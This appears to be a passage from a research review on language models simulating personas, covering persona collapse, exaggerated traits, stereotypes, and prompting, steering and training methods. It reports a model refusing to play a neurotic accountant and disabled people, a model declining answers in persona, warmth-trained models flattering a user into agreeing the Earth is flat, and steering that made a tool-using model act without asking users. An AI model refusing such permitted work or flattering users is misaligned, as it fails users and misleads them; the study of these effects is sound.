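Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, studied sameness across a whole population of personas. They call it persona collapse when a model receives many different personas but the differences between them disappear. They wrote 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, occupation, hobbies and Big Five traits. Eight models played every persona while answering a 44-item personality questionnaire, responding to 131 moral dilemmas and writing a set of self-introductions. The study also included questionnaire answers from 2,058 Americans.

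They treat each set of questionnaire answers as a point in space and measure three properties of the resulting cloud:

- **Coverage** is how much of the human range the personas reach. The researchers draw a sphere around each real person, just large enough to reach a fixed number of human neighbours. Coverage is the share of these spheres that contain at least one simulated persona.
- **Uniformity** is how evenly the personas spread out. It uses the Hopkins statistic, H = U / (U + W). W is the total distance from a sample of personas to their nearest fellow personas, and U is the total distance from the same number of random locations to the nearest persona. Randomly scattered personas give an H of about 0.5. If they form tight clumps, W shrinks and H approaches 1.
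- **Complexity** is the number of independent ways in which neighbouring personas differ. It relies on how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance. Doubling the distance takes in about twice as many neighbours along a line, four times as many on a flat surface, and 2ᵈ times as many in d dimensions.

The last two columns of the table concern exaggeration. Fidelity is the rank correlation between the trait level in the prompt (low, neutral or high) and the persona's score on that trait. The gap is the difference between the scores of high and low personas, in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

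| | Coverage | H | Complexity | Fidelity | Gap (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | .92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | .81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | .92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | .94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | .80 | 4.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | .92 | 9.6 |
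| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | .93 | 11.0 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | .41 | 1.1 |

No model came close to people on all three measures. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained specially for role-play, collapsed the most and gave the middle answer, 3, to 84 per cent of the questions. MiniMax-M2-Her had the best H and by far the highest complexity, but its personas were mostly outside the human range and barely followed their prompts. Much of its variety is probably noise, because when it introduced the same persona three times, the introductions differed almost as much as those of different personas. Adding more personas did not bring any population much closer to people.

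Some of the clustering may come from the prompts. Each trait had only three levels, which allows 3⁵ = 243 combinations for the Big Five, so a model that followed its instructions exactly would produce clusters. However, Qwen3-32B's answers also formed separate clusters when its prompts used the real participants' profiles. The study is also limited because it did not include any of the largest commercial models.

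In the moral dilemmas, political ideology explained at most 0.5 per cent of the variation in answers, whereas party explained far too much in Bang and colleagues' surveys. This is probably because the tasks differed. Most of the dilemmas asked who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, and the prompt told the persona to judge as an impartial observer. Real people's politics might not matter much in such disputes either, but the study has no human answers for comparison.

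The table also suggests that models that follow a persona closely tend to exaggerate it. Wherever fidelity was above .9, high and low personas were at least 7.7 standard deviations apart. If people's scores on a trait follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds are about 4.1 standard deviations apart by the same calculation, so the most faithful models seem to exaggerate by a factor of about two or three. Xiao and colleagues note that personality researchers would call a difference of 2 "huge", but that benchmark is somewhat unfair because it comes from comparing groups that overlap a good deal, while these personas were sorted by the trait itself.

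The d between two groups can be too large because the groups are too far apart or because the members of each group are too alike. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025), one method of simulating American partisans closely matched the average gap in hostility between the parties, but its d was over 50 per cent larger than in people. Its simulated partisans must therefore have varied too little.

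### The accountant a model refused to play

Xiao and colleagues kept unusual combinations of attributes and removed only the impossible ones, such as a five-year-old accountant. One of the remaining personas was an accountant with high neuroticism, low agreeableness and no education. HER-32B refused to introduce itself as this persona, describing the profile as contradictory because such traits suggest "emotional volatility that might not align with a stable accounting career".

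The researchers point out that neurotic, disagreeable accountants exist, and they regard the refusal as stereotyping. The other reason given in the refusal, that an accountant would need some education, is more reasonable, and the model might not have refused without it. The same model sometimes refused to play people with intellectual disabilities, citing policies against demeaning portrayals. The study does not report how often either kind of refusal occurred.

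A refusal is easy to notice. A model could instead agree to play the accountant but make him calm and pleasant without saying so, which would be a more serious problem for a simulation because the results would look complete.

### Rich and poor students with the same answers

*Two-Faced Social Agents* (Suresh, 2025) tested whether personas affect ability as well as opinion. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, leading models in late 2025, played 15 people from low, middle and high socioeconomic backgrounds. Each persona answered 28 mathematics questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, under three levels of stress. It also answered 16 questions about preferences, such as how to spend a windfall.

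GPT-5 and Gemini answered every mathematics question correctly for every persona. Among real students, richer ones do better on average, but Claude's poorer personas scored 95 per cent and its richer ones 91, a difference of about one question. The pattern recurred when Suresh repeated the test with 45 personas and 54 questions, and background then explained 15 to 19 per cent of the variation between personas. Suresh suggests that Claude may have been avoiding a stereotype or overcompensating for it.

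Background affected the personas' preferences in all three models, with an average effect of 0.52 to 0.58 standard deviations. For instance, richer and poorer personas differed in risk tolerance and college choice, but not in whether they preferred to rent or buy a home.

Suresh calls the mathematics result "contextual collapse" and attributes it to the pressure to find the correct answer. But it looks more like the personas had no effect than like they converged. These models could presumably solve the problems without a persona, and a model can't infer from a poor background which questions to get wrong. Plenty of poor students get everything right, so the identical scores are a problem only when simulating a population rather than a single person.

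Even a persona that does imply limited ability may have little effect. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-5.4 played a Norwegian fifth-grader on a reading task and got 97.4 per cent of the answers right, compared with 68.7 per cent for real pupils. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) reports a similar problem with five commercial models. When a persona was told that it did not know about something, its ratings did not reflect that lack of knowledge.

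### Experts, toddlers and accuracy

People also use personas to get better answers, for example by telling a model that it is a world-class physicist. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six models, all now old, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study used 198 PhD-level science questions and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry, and ran each question 25 times with every prompt.

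Expert personas did not improve any model's accuracy on the science questions, even when the expert's field matched the question. On the other question set, they helped only Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose accuracy rose by about 9 percentage points with an engineering expert persona.

Three other personas implied that the model knew little: a layperson, a young child, and a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese. All three lowered o4-mini's accuracy on the science questions, and the toddler persona also lowered GPT-4o's. The young child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by about 10 points, which the researchers regard as a quirk of that model. A lower score is a side effect for a user who wants correct answers, but an accurate simulation of a toddler would score no better than guessing.

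Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes followed its persona too literally. When the persona's expertise did not match the question, it declined to answer in an average of 10.6 of the 25 trials, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant knowledge.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found a clearer loss of accuracy in small, older models. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell from 71.6 per cent to 68.0 with a brief expert persona and to 66.3 with a long one. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts, but did not test this directly.

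Multiple-choice tests cannot show how a persona affects longer work. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran tasks from real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role, both with and without that role. For six of eight models, a judge model rated the expert depth of the replies 8 to 20 points higher with the role. Scores for the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, hardly changed. In one task, adding only "as a data scientist" led a model to include a warning that the usual treatment for sepsis can harm patients with brain injuries.

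But all eight models became worse at obeying explicit instructions, such as writing exactly eight sentences or avoiding commas, when given a role. The share of replies that met every requirement fell by 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 for GPT-5.4 and 30 for Llama. A program checked the requirements, so the result does not depend on a judge's taste. Longer replies did not explain the drop. Replies written in a role also tended to contain slightly more unsupported statistics and names, mainly because they were longer.

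These roles were mostly occupations, and nobody has shown that describing a persona as "detached" or "reserved" has the same side effect. If it does, adding such a persona to a prompt could make a model less likely to keep to a length limit in the same prompt.

### Traits and identities nobody asked for

A persona can also add traits that the user never mentioned. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, gave five open models personas based on happiness, occupation, personality or politics, and rated their essays, posts and conversations on all four. In every model, personas with only an occupation showed a more consistent personality than personas with an assigned personality, partly because the models had trouble playing antagonistic, careless and neurotic people. The consistency could also come from the default assistant character, which is reliably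 agreeable and conscientious whatever its job, so it may not all be due to stereotypes about nurses or pilots.

In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) studied which details models add when they invent a whole person. They gave five older models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked them to describe someone who might have given each set of answers, including age, race, religion and sexual orientation. Most of the invented people were white, educated city-dwellers around 30 years old. All of the people Llama 3.2 3B invented were white heterosexual men.

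The researchers then changed the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait that this questionnaire associates with aggression and antisocial behaviour. These are the shares of invented people who were LGBTQ+:

| | Original answers | Maximum psychoticism |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.9% | 94.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0% | 3.0% |
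| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Amidei and colleagues know of no research linking psychoticism to being LGBTQ+, and warn that the association could present LGBTQ+ people as disordered. Most of the models also made these personas more progressive and gave more of them creative jobs, so they may have associated psychoticism with being unconventional more than with being aggressive, though that would still be a stereotype.

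When the invented people retook the questionnaire, their scores were mostly close to their target scores, so checking only the intended trait would have missed the problem.

### When a recognisable type is enough

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that believable characters are useful in entertainment and that stereotypes can make a character seem more authentic. A novelist who wants a miserly landlord for one scene may prefer an exaggerated one, since he does not need to represent landlords in general. A caricature may be what the user wants when the trait is meant to be stronger than it would be in an ordinary person.

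Training can also use recognisable types, at least at first. A new teacher who has never faced an angry parent can learn something from an obviously angry one, but a teacher who practises only on caricatures may not recognise a real parent who is angry and polite. Some training also depends on simulating particular mistakes accurately. The simulated pupils in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) are meant to keep specific misunderstandings about subtraction or science so that teachers can practise correcting them. A pupil that sounds like a child is of little use for this if it suddenly understands borrowing in subtraction.

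Realistic variation matters most when people draw conclusions about a group from a simulation. A pollster who tests questions on simulated voters could conclude that the parties are further apart than they are, and a company could drop a product because all its simulated pensioners disliked it for the same reason. Ye and Gao's family simulation stands in for research on real families, so it would also need uninvolved parents who differ from one another, including some who occasionally help with homework.

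## Examples, rules, training and steering as alternatives to a bare description

The word "detached" does not convey a parent who usually ignores homework but occasionally helps with it. A designer can describe this parent with rules or sample replies, or have a program decide at each turn how the parent will behave. If the model's weights are available, the designer can also train the model to show the trait or adjust its internal activations while it runs.

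To compare the written versions, suppose a ten-year-old tells her father that she is stuck on her fractions, she has a part in the school play and there is nothing to eat. A father who fits Ye and Gao's description would deal with the food and take little interest in the rest. The prompts below are untested illustrations.

### The uninvolved parent as a list of rules

Rules replace "detached" and "a limited amount of communication" with things that a reader or a program can check:

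> Reply in at most 12 words. Ask no questions. Do not explain schoolwork or offer to help with it. If the child needs food, money or a lift, say where to get it.

These rules exclude most of the faults in Mixtral's 74-word reply, including its offer to work on the homework together. But the father could still write, "You're brilliant, sweetheart, you'll crack those fractions! Pasta's in the cupboard." That reply has 11 words and obeys every rule, but it is affectionate. Banning praise and pet names would still allow "Pasta's in the cupboard, so stop bothering me," which is hostile. Each extra rule blocks one way of failing to portray the construct, and the designer has to anticipate them all.

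Fixed rules also work badly in unusual situations. If the girl says she has fallen off her bike and can't move her arm, the rules may stop her father from asking where she is, even though an uninvolved parent still meets a child's basic needs.

Rules also make detachment harder to evaluate, because once a prompt bans questions, the number of questions mainly measures obedience to the ban. A better test would use behaviour that the rules leave open, such as whether the father later remembers the play. Models in Ji and colleagues' tests became worse at obeying explicit requirements when given a role, so software should check the length of each reply and request a new one if it is too long.

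### The same parent in sample replies

Few-shot prompting would show the model how this father talks:

| Situation | Sample reply |
|---|---|
| The child wants help with spelling | "Dunno. Ask your teacher." |
| The child describes a football match | "Right. Shut the door." |
| The child needs lunch money | "There's some change on the side." |
| The child wants to sleep at a friend's house | "If you want." |
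| The child has quarrelled with a friend | "It'll sort itself out." |

The samples show length, tone and lack of interest together, and none is affectionate or angry. A model that imitates them might answer the girl's message with "Pasta's in the cupboard. Ask your teacher about the fractions."

The model may copy the style of the samples but still offer help, as Mixtral did when it curtly promised help with homework. The samples should therefore include requests that a chat model would normally answer readily, such as the one about spelling. If all five were about dinner and television, they wouldn't show how the father responds to a question about fractions. The model may also copy the wording too closely and refer the girl to her teacher for every request.

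Examples can make a trait too strong and too uniform. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) prompted models to be introverted or extraverted and had GPT-4o score their answers to questions about everyday situations. Few-shot prompts, which include examples, produced a wider gap between introverted and extraverted scores than other prompts did, but nearly every extraverted answer received the maximum score.

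Examples seem to help most when the instruction is abstract. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave three small models personality instructions at three levels of detail: a general aim (such as expressing autonomy), a strategy (presenting decisions as one's own) and exact wording (using the term "self-authored"). A judge model scored the results from 0 to 4. Without examples, the average scores across the three models were 2.35 for the aim, 2.75 for the strategy and 2.97 for the wording. Adding three examples, each pairing a matching answer with a non-matching one, raised these scores to 2.78, 3.19 and 3.22. The high score for exact wording is to be expected, since including a given term is easier than expressing a trait.

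### Rules that depend on what the child says

A conditional version can deal with the broken arm and allow for occasional help:

> If the child needs food, money or a lift, deal with it in a few words. If she wants help with schoolwork, tell her to ask somebody else. If she asks again the same evening, help in one message and then stop. If she shares news, reply in one or two words. If she is ill, hurt or frightened, do what is needed until she is safe, then return to your usual manner.

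The father can now behave differently from one evening to the next and still be the same character. But the model has to decide which condition applies, and a stomach ache on the morning of a maths test could be an illness or an excuse. A model inclined to be helpful may treat many situations as emergencies. It may also fall back on its default manner when no condition fits, such as when the girl asks him to listen to her lines for the play.

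Returning to the father's usual manner may be even harder, because after an hour in hospital the conversation contains a dozen caring replies, which the model may imitate as if they were examples. His behaviour also depends on whether the girl has already asked for help that evening. A program can record such facts outside the conversation and use them to control the next reply.

### PatientAct: a client who has to be won over

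In *PATIENTACT*, Sabour, Ng and colleagues (2026) built such a program for simulated therapy clients. A language model first writes a profile that covers the client's current problem, what set it off, why the client was vulnerable, what keeps it going and what might help. The profile also describes the client's beliefs, coping habits and expectations of other people.

The model playing the client always sees the basic facts, such as age, current concern and usual attitude to the therapist. The program stores the rest as separate memories. Each memory has tags for the topics that make it relevant, a minimum level of trust and, where appropriate, a mark showing that the subject makes the client uncomfortable. Trust runs from 1 to 4 and starts at 2.5. Each turn then has six steps:

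1. The program uses the tags to find memories relevant to the therapist's message.
2. It releases the memories for which the client has enough trust. If it holds back an uncomfortable one, it signals that the therapist is approaching a sensitive subject.
3. The system picks one of seven emotional reactions, such as feeling understood or scared, and decides how strong it is.
4. It picks one of eight behaviours, such as telling a story or resisting. Resistance has seven forms, including minimal talk, changing the subject and agreeing without engaging.
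5. The model writes a reply based on these choices and the released memories.
6. Trust rises or falls by 0.25 or 0.5, depending on how this particular client would take the therapist's behaviour. Avoidant clients gain trust slowly and lose it when the therapist is pushy.

When one client in the paper was 13, she tried to tell a caregiver that she was overwhelmed, and the caregiver called her dramatic. If that memory requires a trust level of 3.5, the therapist needs at least two large gains in trust, or four small ones, before the program releases it.

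Sabour and colleagues ran PatientAct on GPT-4o and had its clients hold 15-turn conversations with a simulated therapist. People with a background in psychology rated the conversations from 1 to 5. The comparison included Patient-ψ, an earlier system that puts a fixed profile in the prompt, and versions of PatientAct with one part removed.

| | Pace of disclosure | Quality of resistance | Realism |
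|---|---|---|---|
| PatientAct | 4.15 | 3.82 | 4.15 |
| Patient-ψ | 3.65 | 3.02 | 3.52 |
| PatientAct with the whole profile in the prompt | 3.40 | 2.78 | 3.27 |
| PatientAct without trust levels | 3.22 | 2.88 | 3.32 |
| PatientAct without the reaction and behaviour steps | 3.75 | 2.98 | 3.55 |

PatientAct's advantage over a fixed profile was largest for resistance. In one case, PatientAct's client asked to talk about something else when the therapist first raised a painful subject. At the same point, Patient-ψ's client described her fear of criticism, and by the middle of the session she was suggesting her own solutions.

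Sabour and colleagues conclude that a good profile matters more than dynamic mechanisms on their own, because Patient-ψ beat two systems with changing states on most measures. Their own ablations make this doubtful. When the model could see all of PatientAct's richer profile, raters scored it below Patient-ψ on every measure. Hiding parts of the profile from the model seems to have mattered as much as the profile's content. But removing a component from a system designed around it may do extra damage, so the comparison is not entirely fair to rich profiles.

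GPT-5.4 also rated the conversations, and gave higher scores to the version without the reaction and behaviour steps on all five measures in the study, whereas the human raters preferred the full system on every measure. A developer who relied on GPT-5.4's ratings would have removed steps that made the clients more convincing to people.

The same mechanism would need a change to portray a father who isn't listening, because he has no secrets to protect. The program could hide parts of the child's message from the model, for example by passing on what she says about the empty cupboard but not about the school play, so that the model could not congratulate her on the play.

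### A program that chooses the behaviour

*State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (Mohta, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) goes further in separating the choice of behaviour from the writing of the reply. Its system transcribes the clinician's speech, and a language model then uses fixed categories to update the patient's feelings and attitude to the clinician. The system also keeps a summary of what the patient has disclosed and which questions they have avoided.

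The program releases a hidden fact only when trust is high enough and a condition specific to that fact is met. Trust rises when the clinician is considerate, stays the same when the clinician is neutral and falls when the clinician is dismissive.

A learning algorithm then selects the patient's behaviour from seven feelings, four attitudes, eight kinds of reply and three strengths, which makes 7 × 4 × 8 × 3 = 672 combinations. While it is learning, it gives each combination the score

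S(c, a) = θᵀφ(c, a) + αω(c, a)

where c is the context and a is the combination. φ describes the two as a list of numbers, and θ contains the learned weights that turn the list into an estimate of how good the reply will be. ω is the uncertainty of that estimate, and α sets how much the algorithm favours combinations it has rarely tried. It usually picks a combination with a high score, and a language model puts the choice into words. The writing model therefore receives something like "guarded, brief, mild" and does not have to work out what a withdrawn patient would do.

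The algorithm learns from scores from predefined checks and a judge model. This is a weakness if such judges rate behaviour differently from people, as the one in the PatientAct study did. Clinicians' feedback could correct this. Mohta and colleagues describe the system as work in progress and report no results, so there is no evidence yet that it improves on a plain profile.

### Deep Persona: layers within one prompt

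Dror, Elyoseph and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Persona*, put most of this structure into one long prompt. They assume that any behaviour the prompt does not spell out will fade during the conversation. The character's outer layer contains concrete rules, such as "Respond in short sentences." The middle layer contains conditional rules, such as deflecting questions about the past until there is trust. The inner layer contains motives that should affect every reply but the character must never mention. A separate part of the prompt counts turns and moves the character between stages, for example from guarded to cooperative.

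For the uninvolved father, the outer layer could limit the length of his replies, and the middle one could set when he gives in about homework. The inner layer might describe him as tired by family life and relieved when nobody needs him. This could help the model with messages that no rule covers, such as the request to hear her lines. But the model can then see his motive in the prompt, and PatientAct's clients became less convincing when their whole profile was visible. Leaving something out may therefore work better than telling the model never to mention it.

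The evidence for Deep Persona is thin. Dror and colleagues tested two characters on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with one session for a suicidal 17-year-old and 16 short sessions for a teenager who vapes. The characters' developers played the clinician and the parent, and the study did not compare Deep Persona with an ordinary persona prompt.

All 17 dialogues were statistically indistinguishable from a combined set of human conversations. Ordinary chatbots passed the same test in 504 of 528 dialogues in one older dataset, so passing it is weak evidence that the layers had any effect. The test also gives credit for responding to new topics, so a father who ignores the school play would score lower.

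### Turning a trait into a direction

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent text as the model reads and writes. Researchers look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait, then shift the activations along it. This method does not need a persona prompt while the model is in use.

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used a method from Anthropic's 2025 paper *Persona Vectors*. It begins with a written description of the trait. A language model turns the description into five pairs of opposing prompts, which encourage or suppress the trait, along with 40 questions and a scoring guide. The model to be steered answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt, and the other half are kept for testing. The direction is the difference between the average activations:

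v = h̄₊ − h̄₋

where h̄₊ is the average when the model expresses the trait and h̄₋ is the average when it suppresses it. While the model writes, the program changes each activation h at a chosen layer to

h + αv

where α sets the strength. If activations had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) and (1, 2), v would be (2, −1). Steering with α = 0.5 would then change an activation of (2, 2) to (3, 1.5). A negative α pushes the model away from the trait.

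This method starts from a verbal description, so the vagueness of trait words is still a problem. If the model that writes the prompts takes "detached" to mean calm, the direction will make the steered model calmer but not less involved. Also, if the model explains fractions under both sets of prompts, the explaining largely cancels out in the subtraction and the direction captures mostly the difference in tone. One could instead extract a direction from transcripts of real uninvolved parents, if such transcripts were available. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that directions for emotions worked better when they came from varied, real online comments than from tidy synthetic sentences.

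Feng and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score how strongly the steered replies expressed each trait, from 0 to 100:

| Trait | No steering | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 45 | 85 | 98 |
| Solitary | 31 | 46 | 62 |
| Compassionate | 91 | 96 | 97 |
| Self-interested | 8 | 13 | 21 |
| Careless | 3 | 84 | 96 |

Apart from compassion, which had little room to rise, the traits that responded least to steering were "solitary" and "self-interested", the two closest to an uninvolved parent. Feng and colleagues attribute the weak response of "self-interested" to safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because carelessness also conflicts with a chat model's training but rose from 3 to 96. The low scores for "solitary" may partly reflect the task, since a character answering somebody's question has few chances to be alone.

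*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) similarly found that some traits are present by default, some respond to steering and others resist it. The study recovered a direction for a resistant trait from a related version of the model, so failing to extract a direction from a model does not prove that the model lacks the trait.

Researchers disagree about whether steering can change one trait at a time. Feng and colleagues describe their trait directions as nearly independent, and adding the outgoing and compassionate directions raised both traits as expected. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites other work in which the Big Five directions depended on one another.

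Steering a model towards one trait can mainly change another. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered a model that could search the web, run code or ask the user for input. Without steering, 78 per cent of its tool calls were questions to the user. Steering for autonomy reduced this to 5 per cent, but steering for deference also reduced it, to 16 per cent. All five steering directions mainly made the model act more on its own. The one for persistence affected autonomy more than twice as strongly as it affected persistence.

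### Training a trait into the weights

Training changes the model itself, so the trait no longer depends on a prompt or steering. A developer collects replies that show the trait, or pairs of replies in which only one does, and trains the model to favour the replies that do. Often the developer trains only a small set of added weights, which can be removed later. Another language model commonly writes the training replies from a description, so a vague trait word can cause problems here too.

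Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, show that training a model to have one trait can change others. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o make them warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models on the warmer replies, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1. Newer models have since surpassed all five.

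On factual and medical questions, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than that of the original models. The gap was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In one example, a user who was feeling down suggested that the Earth was flat, and the warm model agreed. Standard tests of knowledge and mathematics showed almost no decline, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

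To check whether training itself was the cause, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The effect on these "cold" models' error rates ranged from a rise of 3 percentage points to a fall of 13, so a cool manner does not necessarily make a model less accurate. But the cold models still answered the questions, so they had learned a detached tone rather than a parent's lack of involvement. The warm models also wrote shorter replies than the original models did, with an average of 734 characters compared with 877, which is another reason not to measure coldness by length.

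Asking for warmth in a prompt had similar but smaller and less consistent effects. A prompt is also easier to remove if something goes wrong.

*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training also makes models easier to manipulate into producing harmful text. Ibrahim and colleagues had found no such effect on a standard set of harmful requests, perhaps because those requests were less demanding. Cheung and Yang reduced the problem by making the users in the training conversations disagreeable and pairing their messages with warm, calming replies. The side effects may therefore come partly from the situations in which the trait appears during training.

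### The methods on the same measures

Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared prompting, training and steering. The table below gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, when it was prompted, trained or steered to express emotions such as anger and joy. The second column shows how often GPT-4o recognised the intended emotion in the model's open-ended writing, and the third shows how often the model chose that emotion when asked how it felt.

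| Method | Emotion recognised in writing | Emotion reported | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 75% | 100% | 4.9 |
| Prompt with examples | 85% | 100% | 4.7 |
| Steering two middle layers | 75% | 99% | 4.3 |
| Steering every layer strongly | 92% | 34% | 2.4 |
| Training on sample text | 74% | 47% | 4.8 |
| Training on pairs of replies | 58% | 34% | 4.5 |

Prompting with examples gave the best combination of recognisable emotion and fluent text. Strong steering produced the most recognisable emotion, but the text was poor and the model usually reported feeling something else. Self-report can therefore understate as well as overstate what a model expresses.

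For extraversion, by contrast, training worked well on a personality questionnaire but less well on answers to everyday situations and on writing style. Steering a few layers matched or beat the best prompt on both these measures. It also gave finer control over the trait's strength, which matters for a character who should be only moderately detached. In a prompt without examples, asking for high instead of medium intensity raised recognition of emotions only from 75 to 78 per cent.

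Steering works less well for precise instructions. In Xu and colleagues' tests, steering with a simple difference of averages scored 2.81 for general personality aims, higher than a prompt without examples. For exact wording it scored 0.06, no better than giving no instruction. Steering might make the father sound less interested, but a prompt or a program would still have to set his 12-word limit.

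Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a similar division. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering scored 91 out of 100 for personality traits and prompting scored 88, but for public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51 and prompting 89. Steering can evidently strengthen a general disposition more easily than supply facts about a particular person. Steered replies were also much less relevant to the question, scoring 44 compared with about 80 for prompted replies. The average for steering seems to include very strong steering, so a well-chosen strength should reduce relevance less.

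Newer methods try to combine prompting and steering. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains a steering intervention to reproduce what a successful prompt does inside the model. Models steered this way expressed traits better than models steered by adding one fixed direction. The paper used "apathetic", its closest trait to detachment, only to tune the method, so the final tests did not measure it.

Most of these comparisons rely on judges reading text, and a few on questionnaires. These methods show whether a reply sounds like the trait, but not whether the character would refuse to help. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes a useful way to separate behavior from tone by recording how much money a steered model gives away in an economic game and, separately, how generous its reply sounds.

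*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares the effects of prompting and steering on behaviour and self-report in four families of models. The median share of the effect that appeared in behaviour was 0.51 for prompts that told the model what to do and 0.15 for prompts that described a disposition. The corresponding shares for steering were 0.12 and 0.04, so steering mainly changed the models' self-reports. In a few cases, all involving Qwen, steering moved behaviour in the wrong direction, which prompting never did.

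These figures suggest that explicit instructions work better for changing how a character acts, at least for risk-taking. This may not hold for other traits. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with everyday advice, strengthening one internal feature changed a small model's neurotic recommendations far more than a persona prompt did. Neither study tested a character whose main task was to withhold help.
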